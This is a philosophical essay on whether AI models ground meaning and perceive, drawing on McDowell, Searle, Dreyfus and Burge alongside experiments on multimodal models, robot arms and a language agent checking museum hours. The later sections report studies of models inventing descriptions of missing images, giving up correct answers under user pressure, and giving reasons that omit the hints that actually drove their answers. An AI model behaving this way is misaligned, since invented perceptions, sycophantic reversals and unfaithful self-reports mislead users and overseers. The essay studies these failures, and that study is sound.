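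Uneven spacing could break the tie. If one step round the circle is larger than the other 11, only two of the 24 arrangements remain possible: the original and a reflection that swaps the two hues on either side of the big step. If a neighbouring step is also larger, but by a different amount, only the original remains. Real colours are uneven in this sort of way. For example, a strong yellow is much lighter than a strong blue, and English doesn't divide up the colours evenly.

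The other possibility is to use links to things that aren't colours. Linking "red" with "blood" leaves only two of the 24 arrangements, because we can still reflect the circle through red. Linking "blue" with "sky" as well leaves only one, unless blue is exactly opposite red on the circle. A language model has a vast number of such links, so in practice far fewer than 24 arrangements are possible.

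Some evidence suggests that the real patterns are distinctive enough to use. In *Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?*, Li, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues compared text-only models with models trained on images, and found that the arrangement of words in the first partly matches the arrangement of pictures in the second. How well they match depends on things like how common a word is and how many meanings it has. Xie and Alanwar mention that Anders Søgaard, who co-wrote that study, goes further, thinking a model could probably learn reference itself from raw text because the statistics of how words occur together are stable across languages and even across the senses.

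But neither uneven spacing nor links to words like "blood" and "sky" connect the pattern to anything outside it. Uneven spacing tells us which point is red only if we already know that the points are colours, since a set of musical notes could have the same spacing. "Blood" and "sky" are more words, so they leave the model where Harnad's learner was before her first link to the world outside the dictionary. Coelho Mollo and Millière call these relations between words relational grounding. An engineer can find out what the words stand for by aligning the language model with a vision model, but that relies on the vision model. If "red" in a text-only model refers to red, that is because the word came from people who could see red things. The structure matters more to the question of understanding than to the question of reference.

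### Is conceptual role enough?

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in 2022 that a concept's meaning comes mainly from its role, that is, from how it relates to other concepts and what it leads the thinker to infer. Words like "justice", for example, mean something to us although there is no object to point at. They therefore think that critics are wrong to focus on reference, and that we should judge a model by how its internal states relate to each other, not by the fact that it was trained on text. They conclude that language models probably capture important aspects of meaning, but they don't claim that the models capture all of it.

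The view that a word's meaning comes from its conceptual role fits the experiments well. Someone who knows that scarlet is close to crimson, far from green and the colour of blood knows something about scarlet. The view is less convincing as an account of everything we mean. On Twin Earth, the word "water" has the same role as ours but refers to something else. Newman's objection is also a difficulty for a view that relies on roles alone, though Piantadosi and Hill can reply that they never expected role to fix reference.

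Ellie Pavlick also suggests, in *Symbols and grounding in large language models*, that if we can't measure any difference between the concepts of a text-only system and those of a system with senses, we have little reason to say that grounding matters to whether the text-only system is a good model of the mind. If we can measure a difference, the two systems can't be equally good models. This is a fair way to treat a question in psychology, and so far Xu and colleagues have found differences. But it doesn't settle what the systems' states are about, since two systems can have the same structure and be about different things.

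Lyre (2024), in *Understanding AI*, treats grounding as a matter of degree with three dimensions. Functional grounding is close to Piantadosi and Hill's conceptual role. Social grounding comes from taking part in a community of speakers, and causal grounding from contact with the things words refer to. Lyre rates language models' functional grounding as decent, their social grounding as weak and their causal grounding as only indirect. He concludes that they already understand language "at least in an elementary sense", and considers their internal models of the world the strongest argument for this.

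Lyre's view has the advantage of not making us choose between full understanding and none, and it also fits the evidence about blind people. But a low score on one dimension may matter more than an average across dimensions suggests. For McDowell, without causal contact that gives the thinker reasons, the other two dimensions would not be degrees of anything. Lyre would have to show that the dimensions are independent.

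Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz (2026) look for signs of understanding in a model's internal mechanisms and distinguish three levels. A model has conceptual understanding when it forms a single internal feature that connects the many ways something can appear, such as its names in different languages. It understands the state of the world when it links such features into facts and tracks how they change, much as the Othello network tracks the board. It has principled understanding when it replaces a store of separate facts with a procedure that generates them. They add that models often run several mechanisms side by side, some principled and some crude, which makes their understanding very unlike ours.

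Their first level requires less than conceptual understanding in McDowell's sense. A feature that responds to every mention of kettles could be part of having the concept of a kettle, but on its own it is closer to recognizing a topic. Their third level is more impressive because it requires getting new cases right for a general reason. The work on local rules in the Othello network suggests it isn't always easy to tell when a model has reached that level.

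### McDowell on what goes on inside

McDowell has an argument against reading any of this as literal content. In "The Content of Perceptual Experience" (1994), he discusses cognitive scientists who describe a visual system as processing information, with one part sending messages to another, as in the title of a famous paper, "What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain". He doesn't object to this way of talking, and thinks science may be unable to do without it, but he says the content it ascribes to inner processing is only "as if" content. The frog sees a fly, but the parts of its brain only receive and send signals, and no fly is ever present to them. The processing helps explain how the frog can see, but it isn't itself a kind of seeing.

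A probe reads this kind of state. If McDowell is right, we can say that a vector represents a square as white, and predict what will happen when we change the vector, even if nothing in the network literally has the content that the square is white.

An obvious objection is that "as if" no longer adds anything once the description works this well. Li and colleagues identified which square the network's state represented, changed that state, and correctly predicted a whole set of moves. If content explains what a system does, including its mistakes, it is unclear what more literal content could be. McDowell can accept the whole explanation and still disagree, because he never based the distinction between literal and "as if" content on usefulness. Treating a chess program as if it wanted your queen is also extremely useful, but that doesn't show that the program literally wants it.

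A better reply is that McDowell distinguishes an animal from its parts, which leaves open what to say about a whole system. Perhaps the model has literal content even though no single vector in it does. We then have to decide whether a text-only model is more like the frog or the frog's brain. For colours and cities it looks more like the brain, because it receives signals from other creatures' eyes through what they write and has no contact with the things they saw.

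The Othello network is different because it receives the moves themselves, and the position on the board is simply the result of those moves. Nobody had to look at a board and describe it. If a system without senses can have states that are literally about something, a game of this kind is the most promising place to find them, for much the same reason that Chalmers chose arithmetic for his sealed machine. It doesn't follow that the network judges anything. Nor can we work out the colour of the sky from a list of words, as we can work out the position of the discs from a list of moves, unless someone has already looked at the sky.

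## Models with cameras and robot bodies

Most leading models now take images as well as text, and some control robot arms. Training on images may help a model rate visual words as people do. More importantly, a system with a camera can respond to the sky itself and not only to what people have written about it. A camera counts as a sense on Chalmers's broad definition, because it provides input. It is less clear that a camera supplies what McDowell would find missing in a text-only model.

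### From pixels to words and movements

Suppose Anna photographs her kettle and asks a multimodal model whether it is boiling. A small colour image might measure 224 pixels on each side, with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue. The model cuts it into square patches, say 16 pixels wide. That makes 14 × 14 = 196 patches, each containing 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers. A network called a vision encoder turns each patch into a vector, adds information about the patch's position, and updates the vector based on the other patches. A further step converts the results into vectors of the length the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the vectors for the picture and for Anna's question as one sequence, and produces its answer one token at a time.

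Developers often use captions to train image encoders. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe training a network to tell genuine pairs of pictures and captions from mismatched ones, so that it represents a picture of a kettle and the word "kettle" similarly. Developers can also train encoders on images alone, and Xie and Alanwar report that these now answer questions about pictures as well as encoders trained with captions, or better.

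A vision-language-action model uses the same kind of input to move a robot. For example, OpenVLA-OFT, which Moo Jin Kim, Chelsea Finn and Percy Liang introduced in 2025, takes camera images and an instruction such as "put the bowl on the stove". It produces numbers instead of words, and these specify how far the arm should move its gripper in each direction, how far to turn it, and whether to open or close it. The arm carries out a few of these movements, the camera takes new pictures, and the cycle repeats. Training reduced the difference between the model's predicted movements and those people made when they steered the arm in demonstrations.

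Xie and Alanwar tested OpenVLA-OFT, a model that controls a robot arm, over 21,350 episodes on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks. In one group of tasks, a single scene allowed ten different goals, so only the instruction showed which one to pursue. When they kept the scene and swapped the instruction, the arm followed the new instruction 97 per cent of the time. In another group, each task had its own arrangement of objects, so during training the layout alone was enough to identify the task. When they swapped the instruction here, the arm completed the new task in at most 1 per cent of episodes and the layout's usual task in at least 97 per cent. A second system, π0.5, did the instructed task 28 per cent of the time, the usual one 30 per cent, and neither in the rest.

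OpenVLA-OFT could also ignore something in plain view. Xie and Alanwar retrained the model it builds on, using a coloured square in the corner of every training image. The colour always matched the task, but the resulting system followed the instruction and learned nothing from the square. A system with a camera may therefore not use what the camera records, even when it would help.

### Searle's robot

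John Searle discussed such systems in "Minds, Brains, and Programs" in 1980, long before anyone could build them. He imagines being locked in a room with batches of Chinese symbols, which he can't read, and a rule book in English. People outside pass in more symbols, and he follows the rules to decide which to pass back. The people outside see sensible answers to questions in Chinese, but Searle doesn't understand a word. He concludes that a computer running the same rules as a program wouldn't understand Chinese either.

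The robot reply, which Searle heard at Yale, is that the computer needs a body. If it controlled a robot with a television camera, arms and legs, and the robot walked about and hammered nails, the computer would understand what its symbols meant. Searle answers first that anyone who says this has already accepted that understanding takes more than manipulating symbols, since the reply adds causal connections with the world. Second, he can imagine himself and his room inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands out drive the motors, but nobody has told him so. He follows the rules as before, without knowing that the robot is looking at a nail.

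Searle could do the arithmetic on Anna's 196 patches by hand without learning that there was a kettle in the picture, so the fact that a modern model works with vectors instead of Chinese characters does little to answer his argument.

The weakness in Searle's argument is that he is only one part of the robot. No part of Anna's brain sees a kettle either, and McDowell made the same point about the frog. So the man's ignorance doesn't show that the robot sees nothing. Searle answered a similar objection about the original room by saying that he could memorize the rule book and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. That answer works less well for the robot. To take over the whole robot, he would have to guide his own limbs by what the camera picked up, and he might then have some idea what was in front of him. Searle's argument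 succeeds against the claim that a camera is enough, but some system with a camera might still see.

### A model trained on recorded lives

Coelho Mollo and Millière offer a thought experiment that doesn't depend on a man inside the machine. They imagine an implant, the sensorigraph, that records everything a person senses and every movement she makes. Millions of people have one from birth. Developers cut the recordings into clips of about five seconds and train a network, the S-model, to predict each clip from the ones before it. Given a recording of the start of someone's morning, the S-model can generate a continuation of sights, sounds, movements and speech that nobody could tell from a real recording.

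The S-model connects the word "kettle" with the whistle, the weight of a full kettle and the act of pouring, as well as with other words. It has as much sensorimotor grounding as anyone could require. But it has never encountered a kettle, and like a language model, it learns only from data that people produced by interacting with the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that sensorimotor grounding isn't referential grounding. Linking the vector for "kettle" to vectors for sounds and sights connects one representation to others, but doesn't explain what makes any of them about kettles. They accept that the recordings carry far more information about the world than text does, but treat this as a difference of degree.

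The example is convincing about how the S-model is trained, but less convincing about what the model could do afterwards. Engineers could connect the trained model to a live implant, and then a kettle in the room would affect the model while the water boiled. It also doesn't matter much in itself that the data are recordings, since Anna can find out from a film what someone's kitchen looked like. The strangest thing about the S-model is that it never does anything. When it predicts that a hand will reach for the kettle, the prediction is right if the person would have done that next.

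Real robots also learn largely from recordings of what people did. V-JEPA 2, a system that Xie and Alanwar describe, learned from more than a million hours of video and fewer than 62 hours of footage of robots. It then picked up and placed objects with real arms in two laboratories, succeeding 65 to 80 per cent of the time depending on the object. It had no language model. Once in use, such a robot affects what it receives next, unlike the S-model. For example, if the gripper misses a cup, the next picture shows the cup still on the table.

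### When a picture could be a reason

Anna's photograph passes the first part of the test for taking in how things are, because the boiling kettle affected the camera and the camera affected the model. It is harder to establish what the photograph then does in the model. If the pixels merely trigger the word "boiling", as steam triggers the switch in an electric kettle, then calling them the model's reason would rely on the Given. McDowell requires concepts to be active in perception itself, so receiving pixels first and attaching a label afterwards would not be enough.

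In one respect the design of these models looks promising, because they process the picture together with the words and never have a finished picture waiting for a label. But a vector that lies close to the word "kettle" isn't yet a concept in McDowell's sense, which has to be something the model can use in judging. Several kinds of evidence would help to tell the two possibilities apart:

- Without a picture, the model should stop reporting what is in it.
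- When a clear picture conflicts with what the model would otherwise expect, the picture should be able to win.
- A state inside the model that carries what the picture shows should affect the answer, so that changing the state changes the answer.
- The model should be able to doubt what the picture seems to show, as people do with the Müller-Lyer lines.

Perception can reasonably draw on expectations. Anna relies on what she knows about kettles when she sees that one is boiling, and she would be right to look again if she glimpsed an ostrich with three legs. Expectations become a problem if nothing she sees could ever count against them. A model that failed the first three tests could hardly be taking anything in. If a model passed them, the picture would be guiding its answers, but McDowell would still ask whether the picture gave the model a reason for those answers or only influenced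 them. The fourth test comes closest to addressing that question.

### Answers from the picture and answers from memory

Models do badly on the first test. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, about pictures without attaching any. On average, the models confidently described the missing picture more than 60 per cent of the time, sometimes down to the number on a car's licence plate. Four models also kept 70 to 80 per cent of their usual accuracy on six visual benchmarks when the researchers removed the images. This is partly due to flaws in the benchmarks. A small text-only model, trained on the questions from a set of chest X-rays, answered new questions without the X-rays more accurately than the leading multimodal models and the average radiologist. But the invented descriptions matter more here, because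 they read just like genuine ones, whereas a person in a dark room can usually tell that she isn't seeing an object.

Other experiments show that models do use pictures when the question contains few hints. For *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), Singla, Garg and colleagues wrote questions from 540 images, worded to give as few hints as possible. Without the images, the open-weight models scored between 1 and 9 per cent. General knowledge helps a lot with some other questions. In *Ill-Posed by Design* (2026), models estimated the sizes of things in photographs, and on one set no open model given the photographs did better than ChatGPT 5.5 without them.

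The best-known evidence on how models handle pictures that conflict with common knowledge comes from Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*. They altered pictures of familiar things, such as by adding a third leg to a bird or a fourth stripe to an Adidas logo, and asked five leading models of the time to count. The models answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered ones, their accuracy averaged 17.05 per cent, and about three quarters of their answers matched common knowledge instead of the picture. They counted the legs correctly for only 1 per cent of the birds. Removing the background raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, while writing the subject's name on the picture lowered it by 2 to 6 points. This suggests that the models gave the usual answer because they recognized the subject.

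Not all these expectations came from text. Vo and colleagues also drew grids in which one cell broke the pattern, and the models often gave the answer that fit the surrounding cells. In *Seeing without Looking* (2026), models often still reported an object after the researchers had removed it from the picture, apparently because the rest of the scene suggested it. In both cases the models relied on the rest of the picture instead of the part the question was about.

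Later results are mixed. *SABRE* (Lan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5, on pictures such as a chair with five legs, and average scores ranged from 17.8 to 31.3 per cent. These scores exaggerate the problem, because the test kept only questions that Gemini 3.5 Flash had already got wrong. Xie and Alanwar, who didn't select pictures this way, showed six smaller models photographs with an object recoloured, such as a purple banana. The models reported the colour in the picture 64 to 79 per cent of the time, and slightly less often when the question said "banana" than when it said "object". The effect of false captions varies by model. *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (2026) altered the captions of scientific figures and found that Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 mostly resisted the false information, while Phi-4 Multimodal repeated it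 95 per cent of the time.

A sensible observer doesn't always side with the picture, so Xie and Alanwar also measured how much weight models ought to give it. Each model estimated the position of a marker on a ruler from a picture and a sentence that disagreed slightly. If both sources have errors that follow a bell curve, with typical sizes σ₁ for the picture and σ₂ for the sentence, the best weight for the picture is

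w = (1/σ₁²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²).

If the picture is typically off by 0.05 and the sentence by 0.10, weighting each by the inverse square of its error gives the picture a weight of w = 400/500 = 0.8. When the picture puts the marker at 0.60 and the sentence puts it at 0.70, the best estimate is 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.62. All six models gave the picture more weight when it was more reliable relative to the sentence. But under a version of the calculation that treats the sentence as giving a range, the weight changed only 11 to 82 per cent as much as it should have. The models also copied the middle of the stated range in 39 to 78 per cent of their answers. Many of the intermediate weights therefore came from a model following the text on most trials and reading the ruler on the others, rather than considering both together.

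A model that miscounts the legs in an altered picture may lack the ability to count them, or may have it and not use it. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, tested this by first showing models a few solved examples, such as a five-legged dog and a two-legged parrot. With 16 examples, the largest model tested improved by 27.2 points on pictures that defied expectation and by 2.9 points on ordinary ones. If the examples had taught it only how to answer, both scores should have risen by about the same amount. So a large model often has the ability it needs and doesn't use it. Much smaller models gained less, and the examples could not make up for a weak or missing ability.

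*Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports something similar inside three small open models. One of them answered correctly for 138 of 197 ordinary pictures but for only 6 of the altered versions. Yet in about half the cases where it gave the expected number, a probe could find the true number in its middle layers. Copying the model's state from a late layer for the altered picture into its processing of the ordinary one moved the answer towards the altered number, while copying one from a middle layer made almost no difference.

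This closely resembles McDowell's dent in the wax, since the researchers learn from the model's state that the animal has three legs, while the model answers "two". *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) compares such a reading to recovering a word from the ripples made by block letters thrown into a pond. Sometimes, though, the picture does influence the answer. In *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) replaced a model's internal states for one image with those for another, and its answers shifted towards what the second image showed.

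There is much less evidence about doubt. Vo and colleagues tested models on the Müller-Lyer lines and five other illusions, each in its usual form and in a form where the textbook answer is wrong. The models leaned heavily towards the textbook answers and did no better than chance overall. Their answers show that they knew about the illusions, but give no sign that the lines looked any way to them. More encouragingly, Gemini 3.1 Pro admitted uncertainty in 71 per cent of cases when a question concerned a blurred part of a figure, and was the only model in that study to do so consistently.

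These failures suggest that present multimodal models meet the second and third tests only some of the time. They also show that a fluent description of a picture isn't evidence of perception. They don't show that the models never perceive anything, since people also misread familiar words and miss things in plain view.

### Dreyfus and McDowell on skilled action

The tests so far check a model's answers for evidence of concepts, but a robot may not need concepts to act well. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of artificial intelligence, argued in a 2005 address to the American Philosophical Association that much of what people do well involves no concepts. He drew on Heidegger and on Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who wrote about how the body moves through its surroundings without explicit thought. On Dreyfus's view, an expert absorbed in her work responds directly to her surroundings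 without judging that something needs doing, as a practised driver does when moving into a gap in traffic. He accused McDowell of falling for a "Myth of the Mental", and compared concepts to the upper storeys of a building whose ground floor is the bodily coping we share with infants and animals.

In a 2007 exchange in the journal *Inquiry*, McDowell replied that Dreyfus had assumed using concepts means stepping back and applying general rules. McDowell's model was Aristotle's practically wise person, who sees what a particular situation calls for and does it without deliberating. On McDowell's view, such a person can be exercising reason while absorbed in what she is doing.

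Dreyfus then gave the example of Chuck Knoblauch, a second baseman for the New York Yankees. Knoblauch had been an outstanding fielder, but when he began to think about how he was throwing, his easy throws to first base went wild. He could still throw brilliantly when he had no time to think. Dreyfus took this to show that absorbed skill has a different kind of content from thought, because otherwise paying attention to the skill should not disrupt it.

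According to McDowell, the example shows only that detached reflection can disrupt a skill, not that reason plays no part in the throw when things go well. He compared a person and a dog who each catch a frisbee. Neither plans their movements, but the person is carrying out an idea of something to do, namely to catch *this*. Her catch falls within the scope of her reason because she could say why she did it, even if only that she felt like it.

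McDowell is right that Knoblauch's trouble fits his view as well as it fits Dreyfus's. But his criterion depends on what the catcher could say about her catch, and Dreyfus can fairly object that this doesn't show that a concept guided her hand at the time. McDowell has to hold that her being able to answer changes what kind of act the catch was, even when the movements are the same. That is plausible for the act as a whole, since she can stop or decide to let the frisbee go, but less plausible for the exact angle of her fingers.

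If Dreyfus is right, a robot arm doesn't need concepts to be skilled. OpenVLA-OFT learned from examples and follows no written rules, so it is more like his experts than the programs he spent decades criticizing. But he didn't think that success was enough. He thought things draw us to act because we have bodies and needs and care how things go, and nothing matters to the arm. An expert also adjusts when circumstances change. In one test that Xie and Alanwar cite, modest changes to the camera's position or the starting arrangement cut the success rate of such systems from 95 per cent to below 30. Even a robot that overcame all this would have only the practical skill that Dreyfus considered the basis for conceptual understanding, so it might handle bowls and stoves without understanding the sentence "put the bowl on the stove".

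For McDowell, skilled movement is even weaker evidence, since the dog may catch more frisbees than the person. Even if the robot arm succeeded every time, it would be no closer to having a reason for what it does. OpenVLA-OFT produces only movements, so it cannot put what it responds to into a judgement. A second network could describe each movement in fluent English, but if its descriptions had no influence on the arm, they would not be the robot's reasons, just as a commentator's remarks are not Knoblauch's reasons.

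## A language agent that checks a fact and is asked to defend it

A language agent is a language model that can call tools, such as a search or a sensor reading, and act on the results. Unlike a robot arm, which may act well without being able to give a reason for anything it does, a language agent will give reasons for as long as anyone asks.

Suppose Anna asks an agent whether a museum opens on Mondays. The agent's training text suggests that the museum does, so it drafts a yes. Before answering, it fetches the museum's web page, which lists the museum as closed on Mondays, and tells her so. When she asks how it knows, it cites the page, and she replies, "No, you're wrong."

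To fetch the page, the model writes a short text in a fixed format that names a tool and a web address. An ordinary program outside the model detects the format, downloads the page and adds its text to the conversation. The model then continues from this longer text. Its weights stay the same, so the page affects what the model writes only while the page's text, or notes the model made from it, is still in its input.

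### From the old answer to the new one

The drafted "yes" does badly on the test for taking in how things are. Perhaps the museum did open on Mondays until last year, and visitors wrote about it. In that case the fact affected the model indirectly, through what they wrote, and some state of the model may even have had the right content. But the model has only the effects of its training, and it could not treat any of these as a reason.

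People also rely on facts that may be out of date. In his 1993 essay "Knowledge by Hearsay", McDowell says that someone who hasn't seen the news for a while can still know who the president is, as long as nothing has changed. He adds that how careful we have to be depends on what is at stake. We would casually say that a girl at school knows how the furniture at home is arranged, but if something important to her depended on it, she ought to consider that her parents might have moved it. Opening hours change too, and Anna may be about to buy a train ticket, so McDowell would expect a responsible person to check the page. The agent's case differs from the girl's in that she once saw the furniture.

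The agent can defend its answer better once it has fetched the page. Someone at the museum listed the closing day there because the museum is closed that day, and the model received those words. If the museum started closing on Tuesdays instead, staff would edit the page and the agent's answer would change. So the museum's actual closing day affects the agent's answer, provided the page is up to date.

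It is still disputed whether the resulting state has the content that the museum is closed on Mondays. But the agent can act on the answer, for example by moving Anna's visit to Tuesday, and Butlin would be more willing to attribute content to a system whose task succeeds only if she finds the museum open. The agent can also check the page by trying to reserve a Monday ticket. If the booking system refuses, the refusal results from the agent's own action, whereas a model without tools can only wait for another message.

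The third part of the test is whether the page gives the agent a reason for its new answer. That depends partly on whether anyone, human or machine, can take in a fact by reading about it.

### Taking in a fact from someone's words

McDowell thinks that people can take in facts this way. In his example, a tourist asks a passer-by where the cathedral is. If the passer-by knows and tells him, then he has heard from her where it is. Like seeing that something is so, hearing it from someone who knows is possible only if it is so. On a common view, which McDowell rejects, the tourist knows the answer only if he has a good enough argument for it, such as that the passer-by said so and people are usually right about such things, so it is probably true. McDowell objects that this argument leaves open the possibility that the cathedral is somewhere else, so it can't be what gives the tourist knowledge.

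The tourist can trust the passer-by without ruling out a practical joke, but he has to respond to signs that something is wrong, such as the passer-by giggling. Huang (2008), in *Situating Default Position inside the Space of Reasons*, reads McDowell as treating this default trust as itself a kind of reasoning. On that reading, the trust belongs to the space of reasons, unlike the response of a kettle's switch, which is also reliable.

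An obvious objection is that this view makes knowledge depend on luck. Two tourists could be equally careful, and one would know where the cathedral is while the other had been misled by a joker. McDowell accepts this. He thinks even the most careful thinker needs favorable circumstances to know something, and that philosophers who try to remove the luck leave us with almost no knowledge.

So a person who reads the museum's page can learn from the staff that the museum closes on Mondays. The agent could do the same if it understood the page and would respond to signs that the page was unreliable, such as a footer dated 2019. McDowell assumes that the tourist perceives what the passer-by says, so his account as it stands is about a hearer with senses. But the account doesn't require the tourist to have seen the cathedral, and McDowell says that learning a fact from someone isn't like having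 an experience of it.

Tyler Burge goes further in "Content Preservation", also from 1993. He holds that we are entitled to accept what someone presents to us as true if we understand it and have no stronger reason to doubt it. We don't first need evidence that people are reliable. "A Priori Testimony Revisited" (2013) identifies two entitlements behind this, one to rely on our own understanding and one to rely on the rationality of the source. Both can hold without support from experience, though experience can defeat them.

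Burge compares hearing or reading words to using memory in a long proof. A mathematician at line 40 relies on memory to keep line 3 available, but "I remember line 3" isn't a step in the proof. In the same way, Burge thinks, perceiving the words makes their content available to the hearer but isn't part of what justifies her belief. Some critics find this hard to accept, because the fact that someone said so does seem to be part of her justification.

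The museum case doesn't depend on Burge's strongest claim. Somebody had to find out the opening hours by experience, so Anna's knowledge of them is empirical, even if her own entitlement to accept the page isn't. Burge's view matters for the agent because it gives perception only an enabling role, which a digital channel could presumably play as well as eyes do.

Neither McDowell nor Burge requires a hearer to have perceived the thing she learns about, and Burge's reasoning doesn't clearly require her to have senses. But both require her to understand what she is told. For McDowell, that understanding involves the senses, because the concepts she needs belong to a network that bears on experience somewhere. Burge's account of deference allows a hearer to use a concept she only partly understands, so an agent could more easily meet his requirement. Testimony can therefore extend what a thinker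 takes in, but it can't explain how the agent came to understand words like "museum" and "closed".

### What the agent inherited

"Knowledge by Hearsay" begins with two ways in which language matters to knowledge: people tell each other things, and a child who learns a language also acquires a view of the world. McDowell makes the second point in the last lecture of *Mind and World*, where he describes language as a store of wisdom about reasons. The two ways correspond quite well to the agent's two sources. Its training gave it much of that store, including the idea that a museum's own page is a better guide to its hours than an old blog post, and the fetched page gave it one current fact.

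Bianchin (2012), in *Bildung, Meaning, and Reasons*, doubts that McDowell's view of this inheritance is stable. *Bildung* is German for the upbringing that forms a person's mind. McDowell says that reasons exist whether or not anyone notices them, but that we can reach them only from within a tradition. Bianchin thinks that on this account the tradition ends up shaping the reasons as well as helping us recognize them. If he is right, it is less clear what it would mean for a whole tradition, or a model trained on its texts, to be wrong about what counts as a reason.

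McDowell also says that each generation can revise the tradition it inherits, and that the obligation to think critically about the tradition is part of the inheritance. A model could absorb the usual remarks about checking sources and still not check any, so we need to know what changes its answers.

### When the page contradicts the training

In *ClashEval* (2024), Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and James Zou tested six leading models on more than 1,200 questions about subjects such as drug dosages and Olympic records. They asked each question with and without a relevant document. In some documents they had replaced the correct answer with a false one, ranging from slightly wrong to absurd. The models abandoned a correct answer for the document's false one more than 60 per cent of the time. They did so less often when the false answer was further from the truth, and more often when they had been less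 confident in their original answer.

A person who remembers one dosage and reads another on what seems to be a proper label would often defer to the label, so the 60 per cent isn't necessarily a fault. The other two results matter more here, because a thinker who weighs evidence ought to be harder to persuade of something absurd and easier to persuade when unsure. An agent can therefore follow the museum's page over its training in roughly the right way.

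The results in *Task Matters* (2025) are less favourable. Kaiser Sun, Fan Bai and Mark Dredze gave open-weight models passages that conflicted with the answers the models gave otherwise. The models relied on a passage more when it came with an explanation of why it was true, as one would hope. But they also relied on it more when its claim was simply repeated, even though repetition adds no evidence unless it comes from a second source.

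Newer models can reject false text in some settings, as two did with altered captions on scientific figures. But those models could compare the captions with the figures, while Anna's agent has to compare a page with whatever it retained from training.

### Whether the reason it gives is its reason

When Anna asks why, the agent replies that the museum's page lists Monday as a closing day. The reply is relevant and true, and it would be a good reason. But the agent could have produced the same sentence even if its answer had come from something else, because people usually cite an official page when asked such a question.

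In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer, such as a remark that a professor favoured option C. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the model mentioned it in the reasoning it wrote before answering. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in about 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in about 39 per cent.

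People also misreport why they chose something, and nobody concludes from this that they never act for reasons. The agent's case is easier to check than Anna's would be. An engineer can run the conversation again with one word on the page changed to "Tuesday". If the answer changes to match, the page guided it. But the wind also guides a weathervane, which has no reasons, so before calling the page a reason we would want to know what else could have changed the answer.

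### "No, you're wrong"

Anna's last message also affects the agent, which may correctly represent it as a message in which she disagrees. Her disagreement is a good reason to look at the page again. How strongly it supports the belief that the museum is open depends on how likely Anna is to know.

Suppose the agent is 95 per cent confident that the museum is closed on Mondays, which means odds of 19 to 1. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating on evidence, tells it to divide those odds by how many times likelier her message would be if the museum were open. The figures in the middle column are invented:

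| What Anna writes | Times likelier if the museum is open | New confidence that it is closed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "You're wrong", when she contradicts everything | 1 | 95% |
| "You're wrong", when she is a typical user | 2 | 90% |
| "I went in last Monday" | 10 | 66% |
| A newer notice from the museum about Monday opening | 100 | 16% |

A contradiction without supporting reasons is therefore weak evidence, though it should usually lower the agent's confidence a little. If Anna repeats it four more times, the agent's confidence should hardly change further, since she would probably repeat herself whether or not she was right.

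Models often change their answers more than this. In *SycEval*, published in 2025, Aaron Fanous, Jacob Goldberg and colleagues asked ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro questions about mathematics and medicine and then disputed their answers. Some challenges only contradicted the model, while others included an argument or cited a source. The models gave way in 58 per cent of cases, changing a wrong answer to a right one in 44 per cent of all cases and a right answer to a wrong one in 15 per cent. Once a model had given way, it usually kept agreeing.

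The 58 per cent figure overstates the problem because it includes changes from wrong answers to right ones, which we want. Simple contradictions produced the most corrections, perhaps because they led the models to do the work again. Challenges that cited a source were the most likely to make the models abandon correct answers. This mistake is more forgivable, since an apparent citation looks like evidence and might fool a person too.

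Sungwon Kim and Daniel Khashabi's *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) separated the effects of evidence and pressure more directly. Models were more likely to endorse a counterargument when it came as a user's reply than when they judged both sides at once, although the arguments were the same. Casual pushback also swayed them more than formal criticism did, even when the pushback contained no justification.

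Dharshan Kumaran and colleagues found a second kind of influence that year. Models chose between two latitudes for a city and then received advice from another model with a stated accuracy. If the advice is right 70 per cent of the time, a model that is 80 per cent confident should rise to 90 per cent when the adviser agrees and fall to 63 per cent when it disagrees. These shifts are equal in log odds. Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview instead gave disagreement far more weight than agreement. They were also more reluctant to change an answer when they could see that they had given it, although seeing it is not evidence about the city's latitude.

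These models are old by the standards of late 2026, so the exact rates may not hold for current ones, but the experiments still show what to test for. Saying that the agent answers "closed" because of the page implies that better evidence would change its answer and that an irritated user's insistence would not. If insistence changes the answer as readily as a newer notice does, the answer depends on whichever came last, and it is misleading to call either one the agent's reason.

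People also give in to pressure. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, people agreed with a group's obviously false judgement of a line's length about a third of the time, and many said afterwards that they had known the group was wrong. A model might do something similar. Researchers could look for an internal state that still tracks "closed" while the model apologizes and writes "open". Finding one would suggest that the model had kept its original judgement and changed only what it said.

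### Commitments and entitlements

McDowell's spontaneity involves being answerable for one's judgements as well as being moved by evidence. Brandom explains this answerability through what speakers owe each other. His example is a parrot that squawks "That is red!" whenever it sees something red, as reliably as a person would. Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, use the example to explain what Brandom thinks a person does beyond responding reliably. When she calls something red, she commits herself to its being coloured and not green, and takes on a duty to defend the claim if challenged. She is entitled to the claim if she can defend it or has it from someone who can. The parrot takes on no such commitments or duty, though we can use it as an instrument to infer that something red is nearby.

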